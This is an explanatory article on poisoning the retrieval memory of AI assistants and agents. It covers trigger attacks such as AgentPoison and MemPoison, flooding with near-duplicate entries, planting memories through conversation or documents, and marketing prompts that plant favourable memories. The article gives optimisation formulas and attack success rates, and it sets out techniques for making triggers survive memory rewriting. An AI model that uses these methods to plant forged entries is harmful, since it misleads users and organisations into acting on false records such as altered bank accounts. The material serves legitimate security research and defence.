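# Trigger Sensitivity and Near-Duplicate Flooding: Attacks on What a Retrieval-Augmented Memory Recalls

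## How a retrieval-augmented memory chooses what to recall

A retrieval-augmented memory is a store of text entries from which an AI system fetches the few most relevant to a query and reads them before it answers. The large language model that produces the answer can use only what it learned in training and its context, the text it receives with the task. Information such as a customer's preferences or last month's decisions was not part of its training, so it has to be supplied in the context, but there is usually too much to include every time. Developers therefore keep this information in a store, and the system retrieves a few entries for each query.

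Anyone who can get an entry into the store can try to manipulate that search. In a trigger attack, the attacker plants an entry that the search returns when a query contains a particular short sequence of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and rarely returns otherwise. In flooding, the attacker stores enough near-identical entries to fill most or all of the results for a chosen query.

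The technique began with document collections, under the name retrieval-augmented generation. Assistants and agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser) now also use it to search records of their own past activity. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), distinguishes an agent's memory, which grows and reorganises itself as the agent works, from a largely static document collection. Both can use the same search method, so an attack on one can also work on the other, though memories that rewrite entries before storing them make the attack harder.

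### From a conversation to an entry

In a hypothetical company, all staff share one AI assistant in their chat channels, and it keeps a single memory for everybody. A clerk asks it which bank account to use for paying a supplier, Norland Paper. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of a similar set-up: Claude Tag, an agent from the AI company Anthropic for the workplace chat program Slack, serves all members of a channel and accumulates context from what they write.

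According to Hu and colleagues, the raw material for an agent's memory includes tool outputs, the agent's own reasoning and plans, and feedback from its surroundings. Before anything can be recalled, the system first extracts what may be useful later and drops the rest of the transcript. It then fits the result into the existing store, where it may merge redundant entries, settle conflicts or discard material of little use.

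*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four occasions on which an agent writes to memory. Someone may explicitly tell it to remember something, the developer's standing instructions may tell it to save whatever seems relevant, it may summarise a long session when the context fills up or the session ends, or it may turn a task it has just completed into a reusable procedure. The instruction determines what the agent stores only on the first occasion. On the other three, the model selects what to store, so an outsider can influence what it keeps without giving it a command. In the example, a colleague from finance might have posted Norland's account details in the channel, and the assistant, following a standing instruction, might have saved a sentence about them.

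The system then passes the entry's text through an embedding model, which turns it into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. The length depends on the model. *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) uses 384 numbers in its experiments, and *Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) uses 1,024. The list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. The arrow's direction represents the text's meaning, and the model is trained so that texts with similar meanings have arrows that point in roughly the same direction. The individual numbers have no readable meaning. The store saves the embedding with the text, which completes the write.

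### From a query to the top-k

When the clerk's question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into an arrow too, and the system measures the angle between this arrow and that of each entry. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a query $q$ and an entry $m$, with $E$ standing for the embedding model,

$$\cos(q, m) = \frac{E(q) \cdot E(m)}{\lVert E(q) \rVert \, \lVert E(m) \rVert}.$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In two dimensions, a query at (0.6, 0.8) and an entry at (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Most systems scale all embeddings to length 1 in advance, so they only need to compute the numerator. Large stores use an index that finds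 the nearest entries approximately, without checking every one.

The system sorts the entries by similarity and copies the best $k$ of them, the top-k, into the model's context. Suppose the workplace assistant uses $k = 5$ and the clerk's question produces these (invented) similarities:

| Rank | Entry | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Norland Paper's account details, from its supplier form | 0.83 |
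| 2 | Finance team's note confirming Norland's account | 0.79 |
| 3 | Norland's invoice for March | 0.74 |
| 4 | Conversation about a late payment to Norland | 0.71 |
| 5 | General rules for paying suppliers | 0.68 |
| 6 | Account details of another supplier | 0.64 |
| 7 | Norland's delivery schedule | 0.57 |
| 8 | Plans for the summer party | 0.21 |

The model reads the first five entries and answers with the account given in both of the top two. The other supplier's details score 0.04 too low to be included.

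The entry bar for this query is 0.68, the similarity of the fifth entry. In general, the entry bar is the similarity of the $k$-th best entry, which Pathak and Sharma write as $s_k(q)$. A new entry reaches the model only if its similarity to the query exceeds this bar. The bar differs from query to query and falls as $k$ grows. With $k = 3$, the bar for the clerk's question would be 0.74.

A single planted entry with a similarity of 0.90 would easily clear the bar and push out the general payment rules. Both entries with the correct account would still be retrieved, though, so the model would receive contradictory information. To push those out too, the attacker has to flood all five places, and each success raises the bar for the next entry, from 0.68 to 0.71, 0.74, 0.79 and finally 0.83, the similarity of the best genuine entry. An attacker who plants only one entry can therefore manage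 with a moderate similarity, but has to hope that the model relies on that entry.

Planted entries can outrank genuine ones fairly easily, because genuine entries are seldom worded like the questions people later ask. With 100,000 documents and $k = 10$, Pathak and Sharma found that an entry typically needed a similarity of about 0.68 to the target query to be retrieved. The points they planted directly in the embedding space had a similarity of about 0.98. When they searched for actual strings of tokens to match those points, the average fell to 0.77, which was still high enough for retrieval for 92% of the targets. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, ran no such search, and false statements phrased like the expected question still gained 0.32 in similarity.

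A large store offers less protection than one might expect, because protection depends on how many genuine entries lie close to the query. New entries help only if they are close to the same queries, so even a million entries on other subjects would add no protection. In Gowda's tests, increasing the store from 200 to 1,000 entries cut the retrieval of two attacks that used no trigger by a factor of four to seven, but made no difference to an attack with an optimised trigger.

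Some assistants don't use this ranking. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes three designs. The first uses similarity search of the kind above, as in the memory software Mem0. The second uses a separate language model to select the relevant memories. The third, which the paper attributes to ChatGPT, puts every stored memory into the context, so there is no top-k selection for an attacker to manipulate.

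### Who can write

Studies of these attacks differ most in how they assume the attacker can add text to the store. The strongest assumption is direct access. AgentPoison, a trigger attack from 2024, relied on this assumption, and later work has criticised it for doing so because few outsiders can edit a company's database. The objection is weaker for document collections. Pathak and Sharma point out that many of them continuously take in public wikis, forums, crawled web pages, user uploads and support tickets, so anyone who can post to such a source can add text to the store.

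A second route is ordinary conversation. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the attacker was a regular user who could not access the memory store directly or alter other users' queries. In one setting, the attacker tried to make a medical agent fetch patient B's records whenever someone asked about patient A. The attacker asked leading questions until the agent itself produced the kind of record the attacker wanted, then shortened the questions step by step until the stored ones looked like any other user's. Across three agents running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 98.2% of the malicious records got into the memory, and 76.8% of the attacks succeeded. The method depends on a memory that all users share. The workplace assistant has one, so any employee, or anyone who has taken over an employee's account, could try it.

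In the third route, the attacker never contacts the assistant but puts text where it will read it while working, such as in a web page, an email, a shared document or the output of a tool. Dash et al. and Pulipaka et al. both study this attacker, who knows neither the contents of the store nor the later conversations. This route also works against single-user memories, because the victim's own assistant writes the entry. In the example, a forged letter announcing that Norland has changed banks would be enough, provided the assistant summarises the letter and saves that claim. Karunanidhi's system labels each entry with its provenance, meaning the channel it came through, and treats tool outputs and web content as less trustworthy than the user's own words, but the label does not show whether an entry is true.

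### Three hurdles and three rates

A planted entry does harm only if the system stores it, a later search returns it and the model then acts on it. Researchers measure each step separately. The injection success rate is the share of attempts in which the entry is stored intact. Wang and colleagues, for instance, count an attempt as successful only if both the trigger and the payload (the part meant to change the system's answer or action) survive. The retrieval success rate is the share of test queries for which the planted entry appears in the top-k. The attack success rate is the share of test queries for which the answer or action follows the payload.

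These figures are hard to compare directly. Wang and colleagues mostly report retrieval at $k = 1$, a stricter test than appearing anywhere among five or ten results. Their attack success rate covers all test queries that contain the trigger, so a failed retrieval lowers it, whereas Pulipaka and colleagues compute the last rate only over cases where the entry reached the model. Gowda multiplies the two rates, so an entry that the search returns for 14% of queries, and that the model follows 76% of the time after reading it, changes the outcome for about 11% of queries. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for planted memories, pools retrieval over all sessions after the planting. It also separates the survival of the original entry from its propagation, in which the agent writes the payload into further entries.

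Pulipaka and colleagues measured all three hurdles on models from the first half of 2026, using documents written to make the assistant save a false memory about its user. When the model controlled its own memory and the false memory concerned behaviour or preferences, GPT-5.5 stored it in 99.8% of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2%. When the false memory was meant to steer an agent's later actions, the rates were 91.5% for GPT-5.5 and 6.5% for Claude.

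Retrieval depended almost entirely on the later question. For the behavioural memories, the system retrieved the planted one for 90 to 95% of queries on a related topic and 3 to 8% of unrelated ones. (A language model made the selection in this test; a similarity search would give somewhat different numbers.) Once retrieved in a related conversation, the memory influenced the conversation in 42% (GPT-5.4) to 85% (DeepSeek V4-Pro) of cases. An ordinary planted memory is therefore usually retrieved only when its subject comes up. A trigger makes retrieval depend less on the subject, while a flood of near-duplicates displaces competing memories when the subject does come up.

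The third hurdle can stop an attack even when the search returns the planted entry. Gowda gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, a memory in which the search returned that entry for every triggered query, and the model followed it in only 20% of its text replies. When it had tools such as email and file access, the same model carried out the attacker's action for 48% of queries. A payload can also be a false statement instead of a command, which gives a cautious model less to refuse. One of Karunanidhi's planted entries is a short exchange in which the assistant tells a user with 20 playlists on a music service that they have 15. A false account number for Norland Paper would be a payload of the same kind.

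### Why persistence matters

An attack on a single conversation ends with the conversation. A planted entry stays, and every later query gives it another chance. If the search returns it for a share $p$ of queries, the probability that it has come up at least once after $n$ queries is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

Gowda applies this to the 14% retrieval rate measured for the conversational attack of Dong and colleagues in a memory of 1,000 entries. With $p = 0.14$, the chance of at least one retrieval passes 90% at the sixteenth query. Gowda counts in sessions of five queries, so reports this as four sessions. Halving the rate to 7% only doubles the number of queries needed, to 32. In a shared memory, every user's queries count towards $n$, so a busy office can reach sixteen in a morning.

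The formula wrongly treats queries as independent draws. If the store doesn't change, repeating a query retrieves the same entries. A team that pays Norland Paper weekly will therefore see the planted account number at once, but a team that never discusses the supplier may never see it. The formula also leaves out whether the model follows the entry after retrieving it. If the model does so only one time in five, the rate per query falls from 0.14 to 0.028, and it takes about 80 queries to reach a 90% chance of at least one changed answer, which is still a matter of weeks for a system in daily use.

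Persistence also helps the defender. Karunanidhi notes that a defender can intervene when the system stores an entry and, if that fails, again when it retrieves the entry.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

The best-documented attempts to plant memories in people's assistants come from marketing. In a February report, Microsoft (2026) calls this "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Over 60 days, its security researchers checked AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, that tried to plant a favourable memory. The prompts were usually attached to a button that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking it opened the reader's own assistant with the prompt already filled in. The prompt asked for the summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses,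 some of them in health and finance. Free software for making such buttons was advertised as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the memory or how many later answers changed. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and several behaviours that others had reported earlier no longer worked when it tried them in its own assistant, Copilot. Pulipaka and colleagues did measure storage. They tested attacks that had already worked in their simulations on the live web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and each assistant stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases.

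Microsoft's report documents the planting of memories but neither of the two attacks on retrieval. The prompts it reproduces are in plain marketing language, with no rare tokens to act as a trigger, and it describes no company that stored many near-copies to crowd out a rival. If an assistant reads its whole memory before every answer, a marketer only needs to plant an entry. Triggers and floods become worth the effort when the memory is too large to fit in the context and only the top-k entries are retrieved.

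## Trigger sensitivity: how a few rare tokens redirect retrieval

A trigger attack works only if a small change in the query can greatly change what the search returns. Suppose the clerk's question about Norland Paper returns the genuine account details, but the same question with two odd words added returns a forged entry. Trigger sensitivity measures how much such a small change alters the results.

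### Measuring the reaction

Let $s(q, m)$ be the score that the search gives entry $m$ for query $q$ (usually the cosine similarity), and let $r(q, m)$ be the entry's rank, with 1 for the best. If $q \oplus t$ stands for the query with the trigger $t$ inserted, the trigger changes the entry's score and rank by

$$\Delta s = s(q \oplus t, m) - s(q, m), \qquad \Delta r = r(q, m) - r(q \oplus t, m).$$

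A positive $\Delta r$ is the number of places the entry climbs. The larger the two changes, the more sensitive the entry is to that trigger in that query. The same subtraction works for tokens removed from the query or added to the entry.

A higher score matters only if it clears the entry bar, and the trigger moves that bar too, because it changes the query's similarity to every other entry. For the clerk's question, the bar was 0.68. Suppose a forged entry ranks eighth with a score of 0.45. The trigger raises its score to 0.78 and lowers each genuine entry's score by 0.10, since part of the query no longer concerns Norland. The best genuine entry falls from 0.83 to 0.73 and the bar from 0.68 to 0.58, so the forged entry moves from eighth to first.

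### Rare tokens in keyword search

Keyword search shows the effect in its simplest form. BM25, the standard formula for ranking texts by shared words, gives each token in the query a weight that depends on how few entries contain it. If $n$ of the $N$ entries in the store contain the token, a common version of the weight is

$$w = \ln\left(1 + \frac{N - n + 0.5}{n + 0.5}\right).$$

An entry's score is the sum of the weights of the query tokens it contains, each multiplied by a factor that depends on the entry's length and how often the token occurs in it. This factor is 1 for a token that occurs once in an entry of average length, so the token adds its full weight to the score.

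In a store of 10,000 entries, a token found in one entry weighs about 8.8 and a token found in 1,000 entries about 2.3. If a query has four words that each occur in 1,000 entries, a genuine entry with all four scores 9.2 and a planted entry with one of them scores 2.3. If the query also includes a token that occurs only in the planted entry, that entry's score rises to 11.1, above the genuine entry's 9.2, because the rare token outweighs the three ordinary words the planted entry lacks.

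A trigger token loses weight as more entries contain it. Its weight falls to 4.6 if 100 entries contain it, so an attacker who stores many copies of a triggered entry weakens the trigger. Plain BM25 also requires an exact match, so a misspelt trigger adds nothing to an entry's score.

BM25 is designed to behave this way, because someone who types an invoice number wants the one entry that contains it.

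### What a trigger does to an embedding

An embedding model turns each token of a text into a list of numbers and passes these lists through several layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention determines how much each token's list draws on the others. The model then combines the lists into a single vector. Tokens that attract a lot of attention have more influence on that vector's direction. The model doesn't count how many entries contain a word.

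A simplified model shows how much influence a trigger needs. Suppose the arrow of a triggered text is a mixture of two arrows at right angles, one for the subject and one for the trigger, and the trigger's share is $w$. Two triggered texts on unrelated subjects then have a similarity of

$$\frac{w^2}{w^2 + (1-w)^2}.$$

Without the trigger, the query and a planted entry on an unrelated subject would have a similarity of 0. Their similarity rises to 0.5 when the trigger's share is 50%, and to 0.84 when it is 70%. The trigger also lowers the query's similarity to a genuine entry that had matched it perfectly, from 1 to 0.71 at a 50% share and 0.39 at 70%. The planted entry overtakes the genuine one once the trigger's share passes about 56%.

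Wang and colleagues observed something similar in MiniLM, a small embedding model, although real embedding models don't mix arrows this neatly. They compared a query with and without an optimised trigger in front of it. With the trigger, attention in the model's last layer moved to the trigger's tokens and away from words that carried the query's meaning, such as "red" and "light". This result comes from one query and one layer, and the researchers note that a single layer can't describe the whole computation.

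In a second, broader measurement, they took 2,000 ordinary records from a dataset of conversations with personal assistants and added the trigger to a copy of each. The ordinary records were spread over a wide region of the embedding space, while the triggered copies formed a compact cluster away from them. A query with the trigger therefore lands near the planted entry, whatever its subject, and a query without it stays among the ordinary entries.

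Some embedding models are easier to exploit than others. One reason may be anisotropy, the tendency of embeddings to crowd into a narrow cone, so that even unrelated texts look fairly similar. Wang and colleagues measured the similarity of 5,000 random pairs of texts and found surprisingly high values for ANCE, E5 and Arctic, and lower values for MiniLM and aMPNet. Triggers optimised on one model tended to work better on another if the second model's embeddings were more crowded. The researchers suggest that crowded spaces produce more hubs (entries that appear for unusually many unrelated queries), which would make it easier for triggered texts to form a compact cluster.

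The evidence for this is a trend across a few models that also differ in their training. Crowding is not required either, since the compact cluster appeared in MiniLM, one of the less crowded models.

### AgentPoison

Before 2024, one way to attack a document collection was to plant passages that resembled as many ordinary queries as possible. This took a lot of text and made normal answers worse. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) instead describes a search for a trigger that moves any query to a part of the embedding space containing only the planted entries.

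In this attack, the attacker can add a few entries to the store and inspect the embedding model, but doesn't retrain anything. Each planted entry pairs an ordinary query containing the trigger with a harmful solution. The agent reads the retrieved entries as examples of how to handle similar tasks and tends to imitate them.

The search for the trigger $t$ is an optimisation problem with two goals and two constraints:

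$$\min_t \; L_{\text{uni}}(t) + \lambda L_{\text{cpt}}(t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{tar}}(t) \le \eta_{\text{tar}}, \;\; L_{\text{coh}}(t) \le \eta_{\text{coh}}.$$

The first goal is uniqueness. The researchers group the ordinary entries into $N$ clusters with centres $c_1, \ldots, c_N$, take a sample $Q$ of ordinary queries, and compute

$$L_{\text{uni}}(t) = -\frac{1}{N|Q|} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{q \in Q} \lVert E(q \oplus t) - c_n \rVert.$$

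This is the average distance between triggered queries and ordinary entries, with a minus sign, so minimising it pushes the triggered queries away from the genuine competition. The second goal, compactness, pulls the triggered queries towards their own average $\bar{E}(t)$:

$$L_{\text{cpt}}(t) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \lVert E(q \oplus t) - \bar{E}(t) \rVert.$$

If all triggered queries map to the same region of the embedding space, a few planted entries can be retrieved for all of them. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two goals. The constraints require that the agent be likely to take the target action after reading the planted entries, and that the triggered query remain fluent enough, as measured by a small language model.

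Removing the term for either goal lowered the retrieval rate. In one configuration of the driving agent described below, the rate was 80.0% with the full method, 57.4% without the uniqueness term, and 63.0% without the compactness term. For a question-answering agent, the corresponding rates were 65.5%, 25.5%, and 38.6%.

The researchers attacked three agents: Agent-Driver, which plans a self-driving car's movements; a question-answering agent built on the ReAct method; and EHRAgent, which works with electronic health records. They ran each with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 as the language model and with two types of embedding model.

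| Agent | Entries in the store | Planted entries | Planted share | Tokens in the trigger | Retrieval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Driver | 23,000 | 20 | 0.09% | 6 | 78–84% |
| ReAct | 10,000 | 4 | 0.04% | 5 | 58–67% |
| EHRAgent | 700 | 2 | 0.29% | 2 | 97–100% |

Averaged over all configurations, the retrieval rate was 81.2%, and the attack had its intended effect on the outside world, such as a collision, in 62.6% of tests. A test counted toward the retrieval rate only if every retrieved entry was planted. Accuracy on queries without the trigger fell by less than one percentage point.

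Some of the headline claims overstate these results. The abstract reports an average attack success rate above 80%, but that figure is the retrieval rate. It also gives the share of planted entries as below 0.1%, which is wrong for EHRAgent. The introduction claims high success with a single planted entry and a single-token trigger, but the experiment varied the number of entries and the trigger length separately. The retrieval rate was 62.0% with one planted entry and a four-token trigger, and 79.0% with 32 planted entries and a one-token trigger.

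The figures for the final effect are harder to interpret. With Llama 3, EHRAgent chose the target action in only 8 to 22% of the cases where retrieval had succeeded, yet the paper reports a harmful outcome in 66 to 69% of all tests. Some of these outcomes presumably had causes other than the attack, since this agent answered only 33 to 38% of queries correctly even without one.

Adding a word to the driving agent's trigger hardly affected retrieval (78.4%), but adding three random letters reduced it to 46.9%, because a few letters can change how the model splits the whole string into tokens. Triggers optimised for one embedding model also worked on others, especially those with similar training.

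### Testing the triggers again

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested AgentPoison and two other trigger attacks from 2024, BadRAG and Phantom, under the same conditions. The payload was an instruction to refuse to answer, and the system retrieved five texts by cosine similarity from collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million. AgentPoison's planted texts filled the results for essentially every triggered query on all five datasets. On four of them, the model refused in 99 to 100% of cases. On the fifth, a set of yes/no questions, the results table records no refusals.

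The other two attacks did much worse than their inventors had reported. BadRAG succeeded for 35% of queries on one dataset, 30% on another and at most 6% on the other three, while Phantom failed on all five. Zhang and colleagues traced this to the similarity measure. When they replaced cosine similarity with the dot product, which doesn't divide by the vectors' lengths, BadRAG's success rate rose to between 72% and 81% on the three datasets they retested, and Phantom's rose to 97%.

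With the dot product, an attacker can raise an entry's score through the length of its embedding as well as its direction. Since most systems scale their embeddings to length 1, the low figures are the better guide to how these two attacks would perform. AgentPoison can also optimise the trigger itself, whereas BadRAG starts from a fixed trigger and can only adapt the planted text to it.

Gowda found that some reproductions of AgentPoison got low figures simply because their queries didn't contain the trigger. Ordinary queries retrieved a planted entry in 25% of cases, at a similarity of about 0.45. When the query contained the trigger, as the original method specifies, the retrieval rate was 100% and the similarity was about 0.78.

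In these results, the planted entries were close enough in subject to some queries to rank among the top five in a store of 1,000 even without the trigger. Adding the trigger brought them into the top five for the remaining queries too. Optimising the trigger's tokens raised the similarity only from 0.71 to 0.78, so much of the gain seems to come simply from the query and entry sharing a string. However, a planted entry that appears for a quarter of ordinary queries isn't well hidden.

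Gowda planted five entries and counted a success if at least one of them appeared in the top five, whereas Chen and colleagues required every retrieved entry to be a planted one. Gowda's 100% therefore doesn't mean the attack worked better than in the original study.

Strong competition from other texts can defeat even an optimised trigger. When Zhang and colleagues added five relevant texts for each test query, AgentPoison's success rate fell to 5% or less on every dataset. The test was severe because each added text began with the target query, and five of these are enough to fill all five retrieval places. Few real memories contain five entries that repeat a future question word for word.

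### Fragments that attract ordinary queries

A trigger moves many different queries towards one entry. An attacker can also leave the query alone and add tokens only to the entry, which moves it towards an ordinary query that somebody is likely to ask.

Chang, Bao and colleagues, in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), searched for a short fragment $x$ that, when placed before a payload $p$, maximizes $\cos(q, x \,\Vert\, p)$ for a chosen query $q$, where $x \,\Vert\, p$ is the combined text. They didn't need access to the embedding model's internals. In each round, their program generated 5,000 random fragments, measured the similarity each one produced, and made the tokens in the best fifth more likely to be chosen in the next round. Thirty rounds took at most 150,000 calls to the embedding model, which cost $0.21 per target query with the cheapest commercial models.

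The tests covered 11 standard search datasets, with 100 queries from each and one planted text per query. The payload alone never reached the top five results. On seven datasets, adding a fragment of five to ten tokens put it there almost every time. On MS MARCO, a collection of web passages, and ArguAna, a collection of arguments, even fragments of about 15 tokens typically worked for only a little over 80% of queries. On ArguAna, repeating the query in front of the payload worked for only about 20%.

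The attack's success depended on the entry bar, which Chang and colleagues call the level of "corpus competition". The number of texts in the collection made no visible difference. On a medical collection where the bar averaged about 0.64, the attack never failed. On MS MARCO, the bar averaged 0.75 for the queries where the attack succeeded and 0.82 for those where it failed.

The abstract reports near-100% retrieval across 11 benchmarks and eight embedding models, but the researchers compared all eight models on only one of the datasets, a collection of financial questions. On that dataset, the attack reached 100% on seven models and 90% on OpenAI's. A fragment optimised for one model often failed on a model from a different family, so the attacker needs to know or guess which model the system uses.

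The fragments don't have to contain rare tokens. On the financial dataset, their most common token was "business". They work because the combination of tokens has an embedding similar to the target query's, even if it makes little sense to a person. Token order hardly mattered for four of the eight models, which still returned the planted text for more than 85% of queries when the researchers scattered the fragment's tokens through it. OpenAI's model, which is more sensitive to position, returned the text for only 6%.

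A fragment can still work when the question is reworded somewhat. In tests on a public archive of company emails, the agents often rephrased the user's question before they searched. For one type of payload, an email that repeated the original question reached the top five results in 56 to 63% of cases, while an email with an optimised fragment always did. The attacker still has to predict roughly what people will ask and optimise a new fragment for each target query.

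### A harmless code name

Suppose the company with the shared assistant is planning a merger under the code name Larkfield, and three of its 10,000 entries mention the name. Someone who asks who approves payments gets the general rules, but adding "for Larkfield" to the question brings up the three merger entries instead. In BM25, the name weighs about 8.0, more than the combined weight of three ordinary words. Adding it to a question about the summer party would bring up the same three entries.

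By the definition above, these entries are highly trigger-sensitive. A rare token moves them to the top of the results across subjects, and without it they don't appear. They probably also form their own small cluster in the embedding space, as texts about one project tend to do. Their scores and ranks don't distinguish them from planted entries.

The definition should still cover the code name, because it describes how the search reacts, and a search that didn't react to rare names would be useless for finding a project, a supplier or an invoice. High sensitivity alone is therefore no evidence of an attack. To distinguish an attacker's trigger from a legitimate rare name, a defender needs information from outside the similarity calculation, such as who wrote the entry, whether its content fits what the name refers to, and whether real users have ever typed the name.

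A reader may not be able to recognise a trigger even by its appearance. AgentPoison's triggers refer to nothing in particular, so a suspicious reader might notice them. Wang and colleagues make theirs resemble the name of a person, place or organisation, because memory systems tend to preserve names word for word. An attacker who has heard of Larkfield doesn't need to invent a trigger, because a query containing that name would retrieve a forged entry about the merger just as it retrieves the three genuine ones.

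### How a trigger gets into a query

The attack requires someone to put the trigger into the victim's query, and this is its most doubtful part. In *MIRAGE*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) class AgentPoison and BadRAG among the methods that need "query tampering", which they consider rarely feasible in realistic, open settings. Gowda likewise notes that the test with triggered queries assumes some access to the query channel, for example through control of the user interface. In *MemoryDojo*, attackers can't change users' requests, and the planted text arrives in a tool's output.

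Zhang and colleagues are less consistent. They assume attackers can't alter queries, and they exclude another attack from their benchmark because it has to insert a trigger. Yet they test AgentPoison on queries that contain its optimised trigger, without explaining why an ordinary user would type it.

An attacker who can edit queries could often insert a harmful instruction directly, without using the memory. The trigger's advantage would then be its short length and the absence of any instruction for a filter to detect.

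Wang and colleagues describe several ways around the problem. The attacker can hide the trigger in a web page, email or shared document and wait for a user to ask the assistant about it. This works only if the trigger ends up in the text the system uses to search. If the clerk asks for a summary of a letter and the system searches its memory with the clerk's request alone, a trigger inside the letter has no effect. If the assistant reads the letter before writing its own search query, it may copy the trigger or drop it. Rewording makes some triggers much less effective. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each query before the search, AgentPoison's success rate on one dataset fell from 99% to 48%.

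The attacker can also type the trigger. This can do harm if the memory is shared and the assistant acts for other people, for instance by making payments for the finance team. In a private memory, the attacker would only mislead their own assistant.

The remaining option is to use a word that people already type. Zhang and colleagues give the example of "OpenAI", which needs no tampering. The drawback is that the attacker can no longer choose tokens that suit the embedding model, and BadRAG's poor results under cosine similarity suggest that this drawback can be serious. Keyword search avoids this problem because it already gives any sufficiently rare name a large weight. The most practical trigger against the workplace assistant would therefore be a name like Larkfield, which few entries mention and which employees will type unprompted.

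## Triggers in memories that extract and rewrite what they store

A trigger is useful only if the memory keeps its tokens. AgentPoison avoids this problem because its attacker writes entries directly into the store. Many agent memories, however, first have a language model extract the useful parts of a conversation and reword them. In some systems this step stops simple trigger attacks almost completely, but it is much less effective against attackers who plan for it.

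### From message to stored fact

Suppose a colleague posts a long message in the company chat that complains about the printer, thanks somebody for cake and mentions that Norland Paper will invoice quarterly from May. A store that keeps text verbatim would save all of it.

Mem0 processes it in two phases, which *Mem0* (2025) calls extraction and update. During extraction, a language model reads the new messages with earlier context and writes candidate facts, here perhaps one sentence about Norland's invoices. During the update, the system looks up similar existing memories and chooses what to do with each candidate, to keep the store consistent and free of duplicates. In the configuration that *MemoryDojo* tested, Mem0 only adds facts, and it may add none if extraction returns nothing or repeats something already stored.

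A-Mem keeps more of the original conversation, much of which can remain in its notes. *A-MEM* (2025) describes a system that constructs a note, links it to other notes and revises those notes. According to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the released software calls a language model twice for each new item. One call writes keywords, a description of the context and tags. The other compares the note with its nearest neighbours, selects which links to strengthen and may rewrite the neighbours' descriptions and tags.

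LangMem, the standard memory component of the agent-building toolkit LangChain, turns conversations into structured records. Like Mem0, it extracts facts before it updates the store.

### Three ways to lose a trigger

Suppose an attacker posts a false account number for Norland with two odd words in front of it as a trigger. Wang and colleagues describe three things that can go wrong for the attacker.

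The extractor may drop the odd words because they have nothing to do with the account number. That leaves an ordinary false memory, which the trigger can't retrieve. When Wang and colleagues planted payloads without a trigger, the three memory systems stored 87 to 100% of them, but none became the top result for the test queries.

The extractor tries to produce one fact per entry, so it may also split the message, putting the odd words in one entry and the account number in another. A query with the trigger then retrieves the entry with the odd words, which is harmless without the account number.

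Finally, the extractor may paraphrase the trigger. The stored words then no longer match those in the query, which reduces or eliminates the similarity the attacker worked to create.

The researchers built a personal assistant, a medical agent and a financial agent, each with 2,000 ordinary entries in memory. They planted one entry through a single conversational turn, then asked 100 test questions containing the trigger. The table gives the share of answers that followed the payload, as a range across the three agents. "Plain trigger" means the researchers' own optimised trigger placed directly next to the payload. MemPoison, their full attack, adds a sentence connecting the two.

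| Memory | AgentPoison | Plain trigger | MemPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim store | 43–72% | 48–91% | 92–99% |
| A-Mem | 6–31% | 10–18% | 89–90% |
| LangMem | 0–2% | 0% | 77–83% |
| Mem0 | 0–2% | 0% | 91–95% |

AgentPoison failed at different points depending on the memory system and the agent. With Mem0, the medical and financial agents stored both the trigger and the payload in 7% and 1% of attempts, respectively. The personal assistant stored both in 57%, but the planted entry was the top result for only 3% of triggered queries. LangMem stored both in 46 to 79% of attempts, but retrieval was 2% or less. The storage figures apparently include cases where the trigger and payload landed in separate entries or the wording changed, which would explain why so little of what was stored was useful to the attack. Wang and colleagues don't report how often each of the three failures occurred.

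AgentPoison's best result on a memory that rewrites what it stores was 31%, against a personal assistant that used A-Mem. A likely reason is that A-Mem keeps the original text, although the attack did much worse against the other two agents, which also used A-Mem.

Gowda found the same collapse in a separate test. AgentPoison's retrieval rate fell from 100% in a verbatim store to 0% in Mem0, and the rate for Dong and colleagues' conversational attack fell from 14% to 0%. Gowda attributes this to Mem0's rewriting but doesn't distinguish entries that Mem0 never stored from those it stored but failed to retrieve. Mem0 is also slower, taking about three seconds per entry compared with less than a millisecond for a verbatim store.

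### A trigger designed for rewriting

MemPoison counters splitting and noise removal with a sentence in which the trigger and the payload depend on each other. For Norland, the attacker might present the trigger as the name of a branch office and the false number as that office's account. Removing the name would lose part of the fact, so the extractor tends to keep both in one entry. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write these connecting sentences.

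To prevent paraphrasing, the attack searches for a trigger $t$ that looks like a name, which an extractor will usually copy. Let $T(t, s_i)$ be the sentence that connects the trigger to a sample text $s_i$, and let $p_j$ be the probability, according to a small model trained to recognise names, that the trigger's $j$-th token belongs to a name of the chosen type. With $B$ sample texts and $|t|$ tokens in the trigger, the first quantity to minimise is

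$$L_{\text{ent}}(t) = -\frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \frac{1}{|t|} \sum_{j=1}^{|t|} \log p_j\big(T(t, s_i)\big).$$

A token that the recogniser gives a 90% probability of being part of a name adds about 0.1 to the inner sum, and one given 10% adds about 2.3. Averaging over many sample texts favours triggers that look like names in any context.

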